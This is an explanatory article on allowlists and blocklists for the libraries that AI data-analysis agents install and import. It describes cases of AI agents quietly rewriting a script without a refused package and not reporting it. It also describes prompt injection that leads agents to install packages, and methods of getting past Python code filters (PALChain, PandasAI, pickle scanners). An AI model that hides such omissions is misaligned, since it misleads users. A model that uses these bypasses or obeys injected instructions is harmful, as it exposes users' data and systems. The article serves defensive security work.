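# Allowlists and Blocklists for the Libraries That AI-Generated Code May Install

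## What happens when an AI agent installs and imports a library?

A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes code to analyse data, runs it, reads the result and tries again. The code is usually Python, and much of it depends on third-party libraries, which are software that other people have published for anyone to download. The agent's operator must decide which libraries it may use. The operator can use an allowlist, which permits only libraries approved in advance, or a blocklist, which permits everything except items known to be dangerous. Most operators also run the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits the code's access to files, the network, memory and the host computer.

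The decision affects security because a library is code written by other people. That code can run as soon as the agent installs the library, before the analysis has begun.

### One run of an agent

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to forecast next quarter's sales and uploads a CSV file, a plain-text table, with three years of daily figures. Products differ in how the file reaches the code. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a tool that automatically puts any file in the model's input into a container, the isolated machine where the model's Python runs. *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution*, by Blondel, Busser and Loisel at the business-planning company Pigment, describes a system that copies the table into the sandbox, loads it there and gives the model the name of the variable that holds it. The model may never read the whole table. In *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular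 Data Analysis* (Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), the agent's prompt contains only the column names, their types, a few sample rows and the range of values.

For the forecast, the model writes a script that starts by importing four libraries. The first is pandas, to read the table and add up the sales by week, and the second is statsmodels, for its statistical forecasting methods. The third is a less common package that lists the dates of public holidays, since holidays affect a shop's sales. The fourth, called Package X here, has a plausible name for a holiday-adjusted forecasting library, but the model made the name up and nobody has published anything under it.

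Sandboxes for this kind of work usually come with popular libraries installed. E2B, a company that rents them out, pre-installs pandas, scikit-learn and more than twenty others, and customers can add more. Suppose the shop owner's sandbox has pandas but lacks the other libraries the script needs. Python imports pandas, then stops at the second import with the error `No module named 'statsmodels'`. The agent's software passes the error to the model, which issues the command `pip install statsmodels`. The installer, pip, looks up the name on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, then downloads and installs what it finds. The model runs the script again, gets the same kind of error for the holiday calendar, and installs that the same way. For Package X, pip finds no match, so the model rewrites the script without it. The script then prints a forecast, which the model uses to answer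 the owner.

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) wrote this loop as an algorithm that installs the libraries the model declared, runs the code, installs any library that an import error shows to be missing, and runs the code again. Installing the missing libraries typically took two or three rounds. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had the agents make the repairs themselves on fifty programming tasks, with up to ten repair attempts per task. In Python, Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded at the first attempt on 86% of the tasks, OpenAI's Codex on 88% and Google's Gemini Code Assist on 32%. After repairs, all three reached 100%. Only some of these tasks involved data, and some repairs fixed the code rather than the list of libraries, so the percentages are a rough guide to how a data-analysis agent would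 perform.

Still, products rely on retrying because it works, and each retry gives the agent another chance to change the set of packages. An operator also cannot easily predict that set. Vangala and Malik found that the agents' choices of dependencies for the same task agreed as little as 7% of the time.

### Packages, modules and their names

Python programmers use the word "package" in two senses, but here it means a unit of software that an installer such as pip downloads from a registry and installs. A module is a unit of code that a program loads with an import statement. A package usually supplies one module of the same name, as numpy does, but PyPI does not enforce any relationship between the two names, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*. The image-processing package Pillow supplies a module named `PIL`, because Pillow began as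 an offshoot of an older library and its developers wanted existing programs to keep working. The package attrs supplies two modules, `attrs` and `attr`. Several packages can also supply modules of the same name, even though package names are unique on PyPI.

The guide advises against installing a package called `foo` merely because some code contains `import foo`, since the package of that name may be unrelated or even malicious. An agent in the retry loop risks doing this because the error message gives the module's name, while the install command needs the package's name. The two names are the same for statsmodels, but scikit-learn's module is called `sklearn`, so an agent that takes the error literally will run `pip install sklearn`. That is a different package, a deprecated stub. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports about 1.7 million downloads of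 the stub in thirty days and attributes them to developers who meant scikit-learn. This mix-up does little harm, but it would do much more if an attacker owned the mistaken name.

One install command also tends to install extra packages, called transitive dependencies, that the requested package needs. In Vangala and Malik's setup, asking for pandas alone installed six packages: pandas, numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and a package named six. The list has since become shorter. According to its current documentation, pandas requires tzdata only on Windows and in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in web browsers. Vangala and colleagues found that projects declaring three dependencies needed 37 packages on average when they ran, though that average combines Python, JavaScript and Java projects. An operator who wants to approve statsmodels therefore also has to approve the packages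 it depends on, or the installation will fail.

### When a package's code runs

PyPI holds packages in two formats. A wheel is an archive of finished files, and pip only unpacks it and moves the files into place, so nothing in it runs during installation, according to *Use “pip install” safely*. A source distribution must be built first. To build it, pip runs a program that the package's authors control, which is a file called `setup.py` in older projects and a build tool named in the project's configuration in newer ones. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* notes that pip gives the newer build tools a separate environment, but that this does not confine them. The program can still read the user's private keys or leave files behind for later. pip's *Secure installs* says that a default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions",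 and it gives an option that refuses source distributions altogether.

It is hard to judge how much exposure remains. The handbook cites Christopher Ariza, who reported at a 2026 conference that 454 of the top 1,000 packages on PyPI still ship a `setup.py`. That figure probably overstates the problem, since a package with a `setup.py` can also offer a wheel, and pip prefers the wheel when one fits the machine. However, Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* observes that a single source-only package anywhere among the transitive dependencies is enough to make build code run during installation.

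Importing a library also runs its code. When the script reaches `import statsmodels`, Python executes the package's `__init__.py` file, and whatever that file loads, before it moves on to the agent's next line. Installing from a wheel doesn't prevent this. In April 2026, two malicious releases of lightning, a library for training neural networks, started a hidden background task on import while the import finished normally.

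An installed package can also run code without being imported. Each time Python starts, it reads any `.pth` files in the directory of installed packages and executes lines in them that begin with `import`. In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm, a library for calling language models, included such a file. Anyone who had installed that release triggered the code the next time they started Python. An agent that starts a new Python process for each retry would trigger it within seconds, even if its script never mentioned litellm.

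*PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed phasing out these executable lines, and Python's steering council accepted it that April. According to the handbook, the lines will keep working through Python 3.17. Warsaw acknowledges that a malicious package will still be able to run code at start-up through the replacement mechanism, though in a form that is easier to audit.

In each of these cases, the package's code has the same permissions as the program that loaded or installed it. Python does not isolate a library from the program that uses it. Bagmar and Saraf note that a coding agent on a developer's machine inherits the developer's whole environment, including API keys and cloud credentials, and so does every package it installs. A sandbox can hold much less, but a data-analysis sandbox must still contain the user's data, which is worth stealing. Whether a package can send that data out depends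 on the sandbox's network access. Pigment's production sandboxes have no network access and no credentials, and the company destroys each one after a single execution.

### Four sources of harm

Harm can begin with **the model's own mistake**. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the safety guide for smolagents, a library that lets models act by writing Python, lists plain model error first among the dangers. It rates the risk as low but mentions cases in which a model attempted a potentially dangerous command. The forecasting script could overwrite the owner's only copy of the sales file using just pandas, with no bad package involved.

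A hallucinated package, such as Package X, is a name that a model makes up and that no registry holds at the time. While the name stays unregistered, an attempt to install it simply fails. But PyPI lets anyone register an unclaimed name, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them and wait for someone to install it. This attack, called slopsquatting, depends on models inventing the same name more than once.

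**Prompt injection** lets someone other than the user choose the package. It occurs when a model reads text in a file, web page or message as an instruction and acts on it. For example, a comments column in the sales file could tell the agent to install a certain library before continuing. Bagmar and Saraf studied a similar attack, in which an attacker edits only a project's setup instructions and the agent follows them, so the project contains no malicious code for a reviewer to find. The user can also be the attacker, which is why Blondel and colleagues treat all generated code as untrusted.

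Last, the agent may ask for a sensible package and get **a malicious or hijacked package**. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the registry receives some 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most of its malware arrives as new packages, many with names that resemble popular ones. In the litellm case, attackers instead used a stolen publishing token to put credential-stealing code into new releases of a genuine and widely used package, so checking the name would not have exposed the attack. Users downloaded those releases more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined them.

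### Where a rule can act

An operator can place a rule at several points in the run, and at each of them the rule can take either form.

| Point | What the operator controls | Allowlist | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Packages that pip may fetch | Only packages approved in advance | Any package except named ones, such as known malware |
| Import | Modules that the running script may load | Only named modules | Any module except named ones, such as `os`, which gives access to the operating system |
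| Function call | Individual operations in the code | Only named functions | Any function except named ones, such as those that start other programs |
| Network and operating system | Hosts, files and system calls within reach | Only named hosts, folders or calls | Any except the named ones |

A rule about installation has to take effect before pip installs the package. If the package contains build code, a warning after installation comes too late because that code has already run. Either the software that issues the command or an internal server between the sandbox and PyPI can enforce the rule.

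Many sandboxes have a domain allowlist, which lets code reach only named internet hosts. If PyPI's host is on the list, the agent can install any package on PyPI, including one that an attacker uploaded a minute ago. Operators can easily mistake this kind of list for a restriction on packages.

### Installing and importing are separate questions

Restricting which packages an agent may install does not restrict which modules its code may import, and restricting imports does not restrict installs. Python's standard library includes modules that delete files or start other programs. These come with Python, so an install allowlist does not block them. An import allowlist could stop the agent's script from loading them, but it could not stop build code that runs during `pip install` or a `.pth` file that runs when Python starts, because neither passes through an import statement in the script.

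Software does not always separate installing a library from importing it. According to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the smolagents component that runs code locally takes a list of authorised imports, while the components that run code in a remote sandbox take a list of packages to install, called `additional_imports`. In older instructions, Hugging Face told users to add their tools' dependencies to the list of authorised imports so that the remote sandbox would install them. A single list for both purposes fails when a library's import name differs from its package name. For example, the import rule needs `sklearn`, but pip needs `scikit-learn`.

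In their prototype, Pigment's engineers had an install allowlist of two packages, numpy and pandas, and a separate check that rejected any generated code containing an import statement. Their own software added the two permitted imports after the check. The model kept writing import lines however they worded the prompt, so the check rejected code for importing libraries the team had already approved. Each false rejection wasted a round trip to the model and a newly created container. The engineers kept the ban on imports but ran a simple version of the check before creating the container, so that they could reject a script without creating one.

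## Why might a list of permitted packages be safer than a list of forbidden ones?

The false rejections at Pigment wasted time, but they let nothing harmful in. A mistake in a blocklist tends to let the agent install a package that the list should have named, without interrupting the work. This difference is a large part of why security engineers have preferred allowlists for about fifty years. Their preference depends on assumptions about how people use a system, which do not always hold for a data-analysis agent.

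### Permission rather than exclusion

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed fail-safe defaults as one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Under this principle, designers "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so a program starts with no access and gains it only where someone has a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that designers of a large system will give too little thought to some objects, and that it is safer to refuse access to those. They were writing about files and memory on a computer with many users, but the reasoning applies easily to a public registry, where no operator could examine every package.

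They also described security as a negative requirement. To prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, its designers would need to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Anyone who writes a blocklist takes on that task, because the list stops only the threats they thought of.

Thirty years later, Marcus Ranum argued for allowlists in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) by comparing the lengths of the two lists. He called listing and blocking everything harmful "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus product of the time could detect more than 75,000 viruses, and hundreds of new threats were appearing every month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs, so listing those was less work. The essay offers little evidence of how allowlists perform in practice. Its main example is an online banking site that diverted any request not matching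 a complete list of valid addresses, and Ranum reports only that the site held up well.

Incomplete lists of forbidden inputs are common enough to have their own entry, *CWE-184*, in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. One example is a filter that deletes the word "script" from text to keep attackers from adding code to a web page, but misses the word when it is in capitals. MITRE advises developers to use blocklists only to spot suspicious activity, and to add protection that recognises good input. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists under CWE-184 a flaw in the data-analysis agent for CSV files in Flowise, a tool for building applications on language models. A prompt injection could lead the model to write Python that ran an attacker's commands on the server.

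Many of MITRE's examples involve a dangerous input that an attacker can write in several ways. An import blocklist has much the same problem, because Python offers many routes to the same operation. The gaps in an install blocklist come more from delay. An attacker can upload the same code under a new name, and the list will lack that name until somebody finds and reports the package.

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-167, applies the argument to whole programs. ("Whitelist" is an older word for allowlist.) It says that application allowlists can be significantly more effective than conventional antivirus software against unknown malware, because attackers increasingly tailor malware to their targets. It gives no measurements to support this.

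NIST's requirements have since become stricter. SP 800-171 sets security rules for organisations that hold sensitive US government information. In its second revision, NIST accepted either kind of list for controlling which software may run, but called the allowlist stronger. In the third revision, from 2024, NIST accepts only an allowlist, and notes that organisations can monitor software down to individual modules, scripts and libraries.

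### The argument in sets

Let U be the set of all packages on a registry, and B the set of harmful ones. K is the part of B that somebody has already identified, and A is the set of packages the operator has approved.

A blocklist permits every package that isn't on it, so AI-generated code can still install any harmful package missing from the list. An allowlist permits only the packages on it, so the only harmful ones still available are those that reviewers missed or that became harmful after review.

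An operator can also remove any known malware from the allowlist. The only harmful packages it still permits are then ones that nobody has identified as harmful, and a blocklist of known malware would permit those too. An allowlist maintained this way can therefore never expose more harmful packages than the blocklist does, and it also blocks any unidentified harmful packages that nobody has approved.

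Sedgewick and colleagues use the term "graylist" for items that nobody has yet judged benign or malicious. Allowlists and blocklists both admit approved packages and refuse known malware. They differ only over graylisted packages, which an allowlist refuses and a blocklist admits.

Suppose a registry has 1,000 packages, of which 100 are harmful, and researchers have identified 60 of the harmful ones. Over a year, the agents need 70 of the 900 harmless packages. The operator has approved 50 packages, of which 49 are useful and one is harmful, but the review missed the harm.

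| Rule | Packages available | Harmful ones available | Useful ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Blocklist of the 60 known harmful packages | 940 | 40 | 0 |
| Allowlist of 50 | 50 | 1 | 21 |
| The same allowlist plus the 21 missing useful packages | 71 | 1 | 0 |
| The same allowlist after 399 more approvals without review | 470 | about 19 | 0 |
| Allowlist of everything except known malware | 940 | 40 | 0 |

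The graylist for the 50-package allowlist contains 890 packages. An operator who refuses them all avoids 39 harmful packages but loses 21 useful ones. The other 830 are harmless packages that the agents never needed. If the operator reviews the 21 useful packages and adds them to the allowlist, it blocks no useful packages and still exposes the agents to only one harmful package.

The allowlist's advantage shrinks in the last two rows. The figure of 19 is based on the assumptions that staff check new requests only against the blocklist and that the added packages are a random draw from those that remain. Once the allowlist has grown to 940 packages, it permits the same packages as the blocklist.

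Package counts are only a rough guide to danger, however. A malicious package does no harm until someone installs it, so one hijacked package that agents use every day can do more damage than 39 obscure ones. For the same reason, even a short allowlist can lose its value. If reviewers approve every request that is not on the blocklist, an agent waits longer for the same packages it would have got under the blocklist.

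Careful review slows this decline but does not stop it. If each approved package independently has a 1% chance of turning harmful during a year, the chance that at least one of n packages does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% for 50 packages and 99% for 470. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows with n for any figure between 0 and 100%. The count n must also include transitive dependencies.

### Which mistakes people notice

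Comparing the lists as sets assumes that both rules work perfectly. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered mistakes. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse it, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding things tends to let them through, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

If the shop owner's allowlist lacks statsmodels, the forecast stops with an error, and somebody can fix the list that afternoon. A blocklist might lack an entry for a malicious holiday calendar package. That package could copy the sales file to an attacker and still return the right dates, so the owner would get a good forecast and have no reason to look further. Over time, people correct the allowlist in response to complaints, while the blocklist improves only when somebody discovers malware.

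This reasoning depends on a human user who complains, and an agent may not. When pip found no match for Package X, the model rewrote the script without it. It could do the same if a holiday calendar were refused, and the owner would receive a forecast that ignores holidays, perhaps without any mention of the refusal. So an operator who uses an allowlist with agents has to record refusals and have someone read the record, or wrong refusals may go unnoticed too. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend testing an allowlist before enforcing it, using a monitoring mode that logs what runs, including items not on the list, but blocks nothing.

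Refusal is not always safe either. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, questions denying access by default in machines such as cars and aircraft, where a refusal at the wrong moment can be dangerous. Sedgewick and colleagues have a similar worry about industrial control systems, which must keep working even during an attack. The objection matters little for most data analysis, because a late sales forecast rarely endangers anyone. It would matter more if a hospital or a power company acted on an agent's results within minutes.

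### When the advantage holds

Ranum's comparison worked because a list of 30 programs is short and would still be enough next month. In a package registry, however, harmless packages may well outnumber malicious ones, as they do in the toy example, where a full list of the harmful packages would be much shorter than a full list of the harmless ones. The argument still holds because the operator needs to list only the 70 useful packages, and because attackers do not announce which of their packages are harmful.

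Whether an agent's needs are small and stable depends on its job. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, allowlists are more practical on centrally managed computers with a consistent workload, and often infeasible on phones whose owners want many different apps. An agent that writes the same sales report every week resembles the managed computer, while one that takes questions from any user is closer to the phone. Vangala and Malik found that agents can choose very different packages for the same task, so even a fixed task may not produce a fixed list. Ranum asked executives who said their networks were too complicated to list how they could call themselves technology officers if they didn't know what their technology was doing. His argument is less convincing when a model picks the packages afresh on each run, though an operator can narrow the choice by giving the model the approved list.

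An allowlist also depends on someone checking what it approves. Sedgewick and colleagues warn against approving a program by its filename alone, because a file keeps its name when an attacker infects or replaces it. They prefer to combine the publisher's digital signature with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. But every update also changes the hash, so someone must add the new one to the list. The same choice arises with packages. An allowlist that approved litellm by name, without restricting versions, would have admitted the malicious releases along with the good ones.

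To reduce this work, many allowlisting products let an operator designate trusted updaters, whose files are added to the list automatically. An attacker who compromises one of these updaters could compromise every computer that relies on the list.

Entries on an allowlist can also become a hazard. Websites can use a kind of allowlist, called a Content Security Policy, to name the hosts from which a page may load scripts. Roth, Barron and colleagues traced these policies through archived copies of 10,000 popular sites and found that attackers could bypass seemingly secure ones through expired or misspelt domains. A misspelt name on an install allowlist would create a similar opening if nobody had registered it, since an attacker could publish a package under the name the operator had already approved.

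Finally, the agent must have no way around the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder call this complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access, including those during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For an agent, that means checking installs in the retry loop and transitive dependencies as well as the first command. Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish real protection from mechanisms that prevent mistakes but that a user can deliberately bypass. A line in the prompt telling the model to install only approved packages is one of these bypassable mechanisms. It may prevent many careless installs, but a prompt injection can include an instruction to ignore it.

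### The case for blocklists

In *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued the other side. He observed that blocklists suit places that admit almost everyone, such as a casino that lets anybody gamble except the few people in its black book. He put most computers in this category because people use them for such varied work that limiting them to a fixed set of applications makes no sense. The exceptions were machines with a narrow purpose, such as those in hotel lobbies. He also considered the loss of freedom a drawback, since whoever keeps the allowlist decides what everyone else can run.

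Much data analysis is open-ended. An analyst might ask about customer reviews on Monday and satellite images on Tuesday, and not know the week before which packages either question would need. A blocklist lets the analyst do both jobs without listing the packages in advance.

A blocklist is also easier to start. The operator can subscribe to someone else's list of known malware and block almost no useful packages on the first day, whereas Sedgewick and colleagues tell organisations to expect an allowlist to need dedicated staff. Ranum concedes that paying for a list of bad things is easier than making one's own list of good ones, but complains that the subscriptions add up. Miessler, in *Markus Ranum, an Idealist to a Fault*, agrees that allowing only what is good is a great idea, but finds it impractical for ordinary administrators, who maintain systems that other people wrote and barely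 have the power to get patches installed. An agent's operator is in a similar position, because a model chooses the packages and strangers write them.

How well a blocklist protects depends on the attacker. Tubin, writing for the security vendor Trusteer, argues in *Blacklisting, Whitelisting and the Way Forward* that blocklists work against large, untargeted attacks when defenders share information in real time, because updating the list then takes less effort than changing the malware. An attacker who targets a single company can prepare for months and use something that no list contains. Malicious packages that imitate popular names are fairly similar to untargeted attacks, while a package written to steal one firm's sales data would be a targeted one.

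Blocklists are useful against accidents too, since nobody is trying to evade them. An entry for the deprecated `sklearn` stub, with a message pointing to scikit-learn, would correct a common error with almost no effort. However, an agent that keeps retrying may accidentally find another way to perform a forbidden operation without intending to evade the rule.

Even an operator with a good allowlist will sometimes want a blocklist. In *the blacklist value proposition*, Kurt Wismer (2008) points out that every defence has cases it does not handle, and that listing the few known offenders is faster and cheaper than redesigning the defence around them. Wismer grants that a blocklist misses new malware, but adds that new malware eventually becomes known. In the litellm attack, an operator who had approved the package by name could have blocked the malicious releases as soon as the warning came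 out, without withdrawing a library that other work depended on. The block would have come too late for any agent that had already installed one of those releases.

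## Can dangerous Python modules be blocked one by one?

A module blocklist bars ordinary parts of Python that code can misuse, such as `os` and `subprocess`, whereas a block on the malicious litellm releases bars malware. The module blocklist catches code that uses a listed module openly, which covers many of a model's own mistakes, but it is much weaker against someone trying to get past it.

### Checking a script before it runs

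The usual method is to check the model's script before running it. Python can parse the script into a syntax tree, which has a node for each import, function call and other element of the code. The checker compares every imported module and called function in the tree with its blocklist. If it finds a match, it returns an error instead of running the script, and the model can then write another version.

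A typical list includes `os`, which can delete files and run operating-system commands, and `subprocess`, which starts other programs. It usually also includes `eval` and `exec`, two built-in functions that run text as Python code. Checking the tree is more accurate than searching the text. If the sales file had a column called "os", for online sales, a text search might stop the script, but the tree records the column name as text, not as an import.

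The forecasting script imports pandas, statsmodels and the holiday calendar, so it passes. If the model added `import os` and a line to delete the CSV file after reading it, the checker would reject the script. It would also wrongly reject a script that imported `os` only to find the CSV file's folder. A checker that compares only the last part of a function's name would block the `eval` method in pandas, which analysts use to calculate a new column from a formula.

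The blocklist also has to name every module that can perform the same operation. Python's `shutil` and `pathlib` can delete files too, so a model that gets an error for `os` might try one of them next. Pandas can overwrite the sales file, but the operator can't block pandas without stopping the analysis.

### Why forbidden modules stay within reach

The checker examines only the model's script. It can't apply the same rule to the libraries, because pandas itself imports `os` and would not load without it. A library that imports a module usually keeps a reference to it that other code can follow, so a script can reach `os` through a permitted library without importing `os` itself. Large libraries hold many of these references, some several layers deep, and the references change from version to version.

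A script can also build a module's name while it runs, by joining fragments of text or decoding what look like random characters. The syntax tree then contains only the fragments or the encoded text, because the full name does not exist until after the check.

Python also lets a program inspect its own workings, which is called introspection, and this causes a further problem. Each value links to its type, each type links to related types, and a function written in Python links to the variables of the module that defined it. A script can follow such links from a harmless table to something the operator meant to hide. Python's developers can't simply remove introspection, because debuggers and testing tools depend on it.

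Checking at run time doesn't solve this if the check is part of the Python program. Python can call functions, known as audit hooks, when a program takes an action such as opening a file, and these hooks can stop the program. But Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* added a warning that malicious code can trivially disable or bypass hooks installed from Python code.

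### Python's abandoned sandboxes

Python once had an official way to run untrusted code. The Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* describes a "padded cell" where untrusted code could reach sensitive resources only through interfaces that trusted code provided. Python's developers disabled the two modules involved, rexec and Bastion, in version 2.3 because of "various known and not readily fixable security holes".

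The cause was a change in Python 2.2 that merged the built-in types with programmer-defined classes, giving ordinary objects new capabilities that rexec did not guard. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, explained in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+* that a fix would require rethinking the security implications of all that new code, and that nobody had signed up to do the work. Anyone who maintains a module blocklist has a similar job, since each new version of Python or of a permitted library can open another way around the list.

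Victor Stinner, a Python developer, tried again in 2010 with pysandbox, which hid dangerous functions from untrusted code. *Add a frozendict builtin type* (Stinner, 2012) describes the design as mostly a blacklist, so that any omission would create a vulnerability. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) recounts the omissions that people found. Three months after the first release, somebody discovered that code could alter the dictionary in which Python keeps its built-in functions. Stinner blocked the common ways of deleting dictionary entries, but just afterwards somebody found another way to alter the dictionary. People found more holes seven months later.

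In 2013, participants in a security contest found two more holes in less than a day. One involved the function that compiles Python code. When compilation fails, Python's error message includes the faulty line, so untrusted code could read a file on the disk by having Python report errors in it. Few people listing the ways to read a file would think of the compiler's error messages. Stinner took this hole as proof that nobody could put a secure sandbox inside the standard version of Python. A single bug was enough to escape, and any of the more than 126,000 lines of C in Python's core could contain one.

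The fixes also made pysandbox hard to use, and the longer blocklist still didn't make it safe. By the end it blocked even deleting an entry from a dictionary, and Stinner judged it impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. A sales forecast needs far more of the language than that.

Stinner advised putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox. The project's page, *pysandbox*, now has the same advice: "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite". Tismer (2013), in a reply under the same title as Stinner's post, said he had been about to use pysandbox in production before noticing its flaws. Three years later, another developer proposed a design that analysed the syntax tree and guarded the function that looks up an object's attributes. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, found many problems in the code and replied that the design was still not enough.

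### PALChain's four forbidden functions

Developers of tools for language models later ran into the same problem. LangChain is a popular open-source library for building applications on these models. Its PALChain component sent a maths question to a model, received Python code in return and ran it. In July 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) recorded that an attacker could use PALChain to run any code. A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw. LangChain's developers moved the component to a separate package for experimental features and tried to fix it there.

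The security company Palo Alto Networks has described a syntax-tree check it used. The check could ban all import statements and refuse calls to any of four functions: `system`, `exec`, `execfile` and `eval`. Blocking `execfile` was useless because Python 3 has no such function. The company's researchers got past the check with a built-in function that takes a module's name as text and imports it. This appears in the syntax tree as a function call, not an import statement, and the function was not on the blocklist, so a script could still import any module when all import statements were banned.

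The advisories support this account. OSV's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) attributes the flaw to the same built-in function, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes it as a bypass of the earlier fix, affecting versions before 0.0.306. Palo Alto Networks also gives that version number, but elsewhere in the same article it says the four-function list lasted until version 0.3.5, probably by mistake. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

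LangChain's developers responded with a longer blocklist. According to the vulnerability database Safety, they tried to fix the problem several times, but the fixes were incomplete. The database lists two more CVE numbers from 2024.

Pigment's ban on import statements could have had the same gap. But Pigment ran the code in a container, so any code that got past the check would have had access to much less than it would on an application's own server.

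### A sales question that ran a program

The closest case to the shop owner's agent involves PandasAI, a library that turns questions about a table into Python code and runs it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, reviewed an internal analytics tool built on the library. PandasAI filtered the generated code to restrict dangerous operations, but the team got past the filter by calling functions from untrusted libraries that the trusted libraries had imported.

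In one demonstration, the user asked only which five countries had the highest sales. The team replaced the language model with a stand-in that returned hostile code, which started another program on the computer. This tested the filter without depending on whether a real model would write such code. The team also used prompt injection to make a model produce the hostile code.

The repairs took a long time. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a first set of fixes that July and confirmed in November that they stopped NVIDIA's original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent an updated demonstration that got past the fixes. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, issued CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025.

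The maintainers later added a language model that checks whether code is safe, and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA expects people to bypass the model too, and regards sandboxing as the only reliable boundary. It still recommends filters as an extra layer of defense, since they reduce opportunistic attacks.

This weakness affects both allowlists and blocklists. An import allowlist that permits pandas can also expose whatever pandas has imported, unless the checker controls access to pandas's attributes.

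### Counting what blocklists miss

The cases so far show that people can get past blocklists, but not how often harmful code does. Research on pickle files gives some numbers. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and people often use it to share trained machine-learning models. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. These instructions can import and call functions, so loading a malicious file can run an attacker's code. This risk applies to data analysis because pandas can load pickle files.

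A scanner compares the functions the file would import with a list before the file is loaded. A restricted loader applies a list while it rebuilds the object, and stops if the file calls for anything not on the list. Both check functions mainly by name, as a syntax-tree checker does.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested scanners and loaders on 252 harmless models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) used 3,000 harmless models and compared older attacks with newer ones. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. About a third of these came from *PickleBall*, so the *DITTO* and *PickleBall* tests are not independent.

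| Test | Tool | Type of list | Malicious files missed | Harmless files refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan | Blocklist | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| Kellas and colleagues | PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| Kellas and colleagues | PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
| Pradhan and colleagues | ModelScan | Blocklist | 1 of 85 older, 57 of 57 newer | 0 of 3,000 |
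| Pradhan and colleagues | PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist | 0 of 85 older, 0 of 57 newer | 54 of 3,000 |
| Qin and colleagues | ModelScan | Blocklist | 8.4% of those it could scan | 4.9% of those it could scan |
| Qin and colleagues | Fickling | Very short allowlist | 1.2% of those it could scan | 99.5% of those it could scan |

The blocklist's results depend heavily on the age of the attack. The older malicious models mostly used `exec`, which is on most scanners' lists. Other researchers had built the 57 newer ones to demonstrate attacks that used unlisted functions from popular libraries. ModelScan missed all 57, which shows what a determined attacker can achieve but is weak evidence of how well it detects the average malicious file. Of the nine files that ModelScan missed in the test by Kellas and colleagues, five used functions absent from its blocklist, and three loaded more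 code at run time, which a scan beforehand could not detect.

The allowlists missed far fewer malicious models but rejected more harmless ones. All 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader rejected came from four of the 16 libraries in the test. PyTorch's developers had written the allowlist for their own library's models, and these four libraries needed functions that were not on it. Kellas and colleagues' own tool, PickleBall, creates a separate allowlist for each library from its source code. This reduced the number of harmless models rejected to 51 without letting any malicious model through.

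Refusals can also lead people to turn off the protection. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, disabled PyTorch's restricted loading so that their models would still load, which left users to rely on scanners. Fickling's alarms, meanwhile, carry almost no information, because its default allowlist permits so few functions that it flags nearly every file.

An allowlist can fail too. Pradhan and colleagues devised an attack that tampers with a module the allowlist permits, so that a trusted name leads to hostile code. PyTorch's loader caught only 39 of 1,000 models that used the attack, because it checked the module's name but not whether its contents had changed.

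Another scanner, PickleScan, has a blocklist of dangerous functions and gives a milder warning about functions it does not recognise. Pradhan and colleagues found that it caught only seven of the 57 newer attacks, while Qin and colleagues found that it missed no malicious file it could scan but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. The studies probably differ in whether they counted the milder warning as a detection. If so, PickleScan's score depends mostly on how the user treats unrecognised functions.

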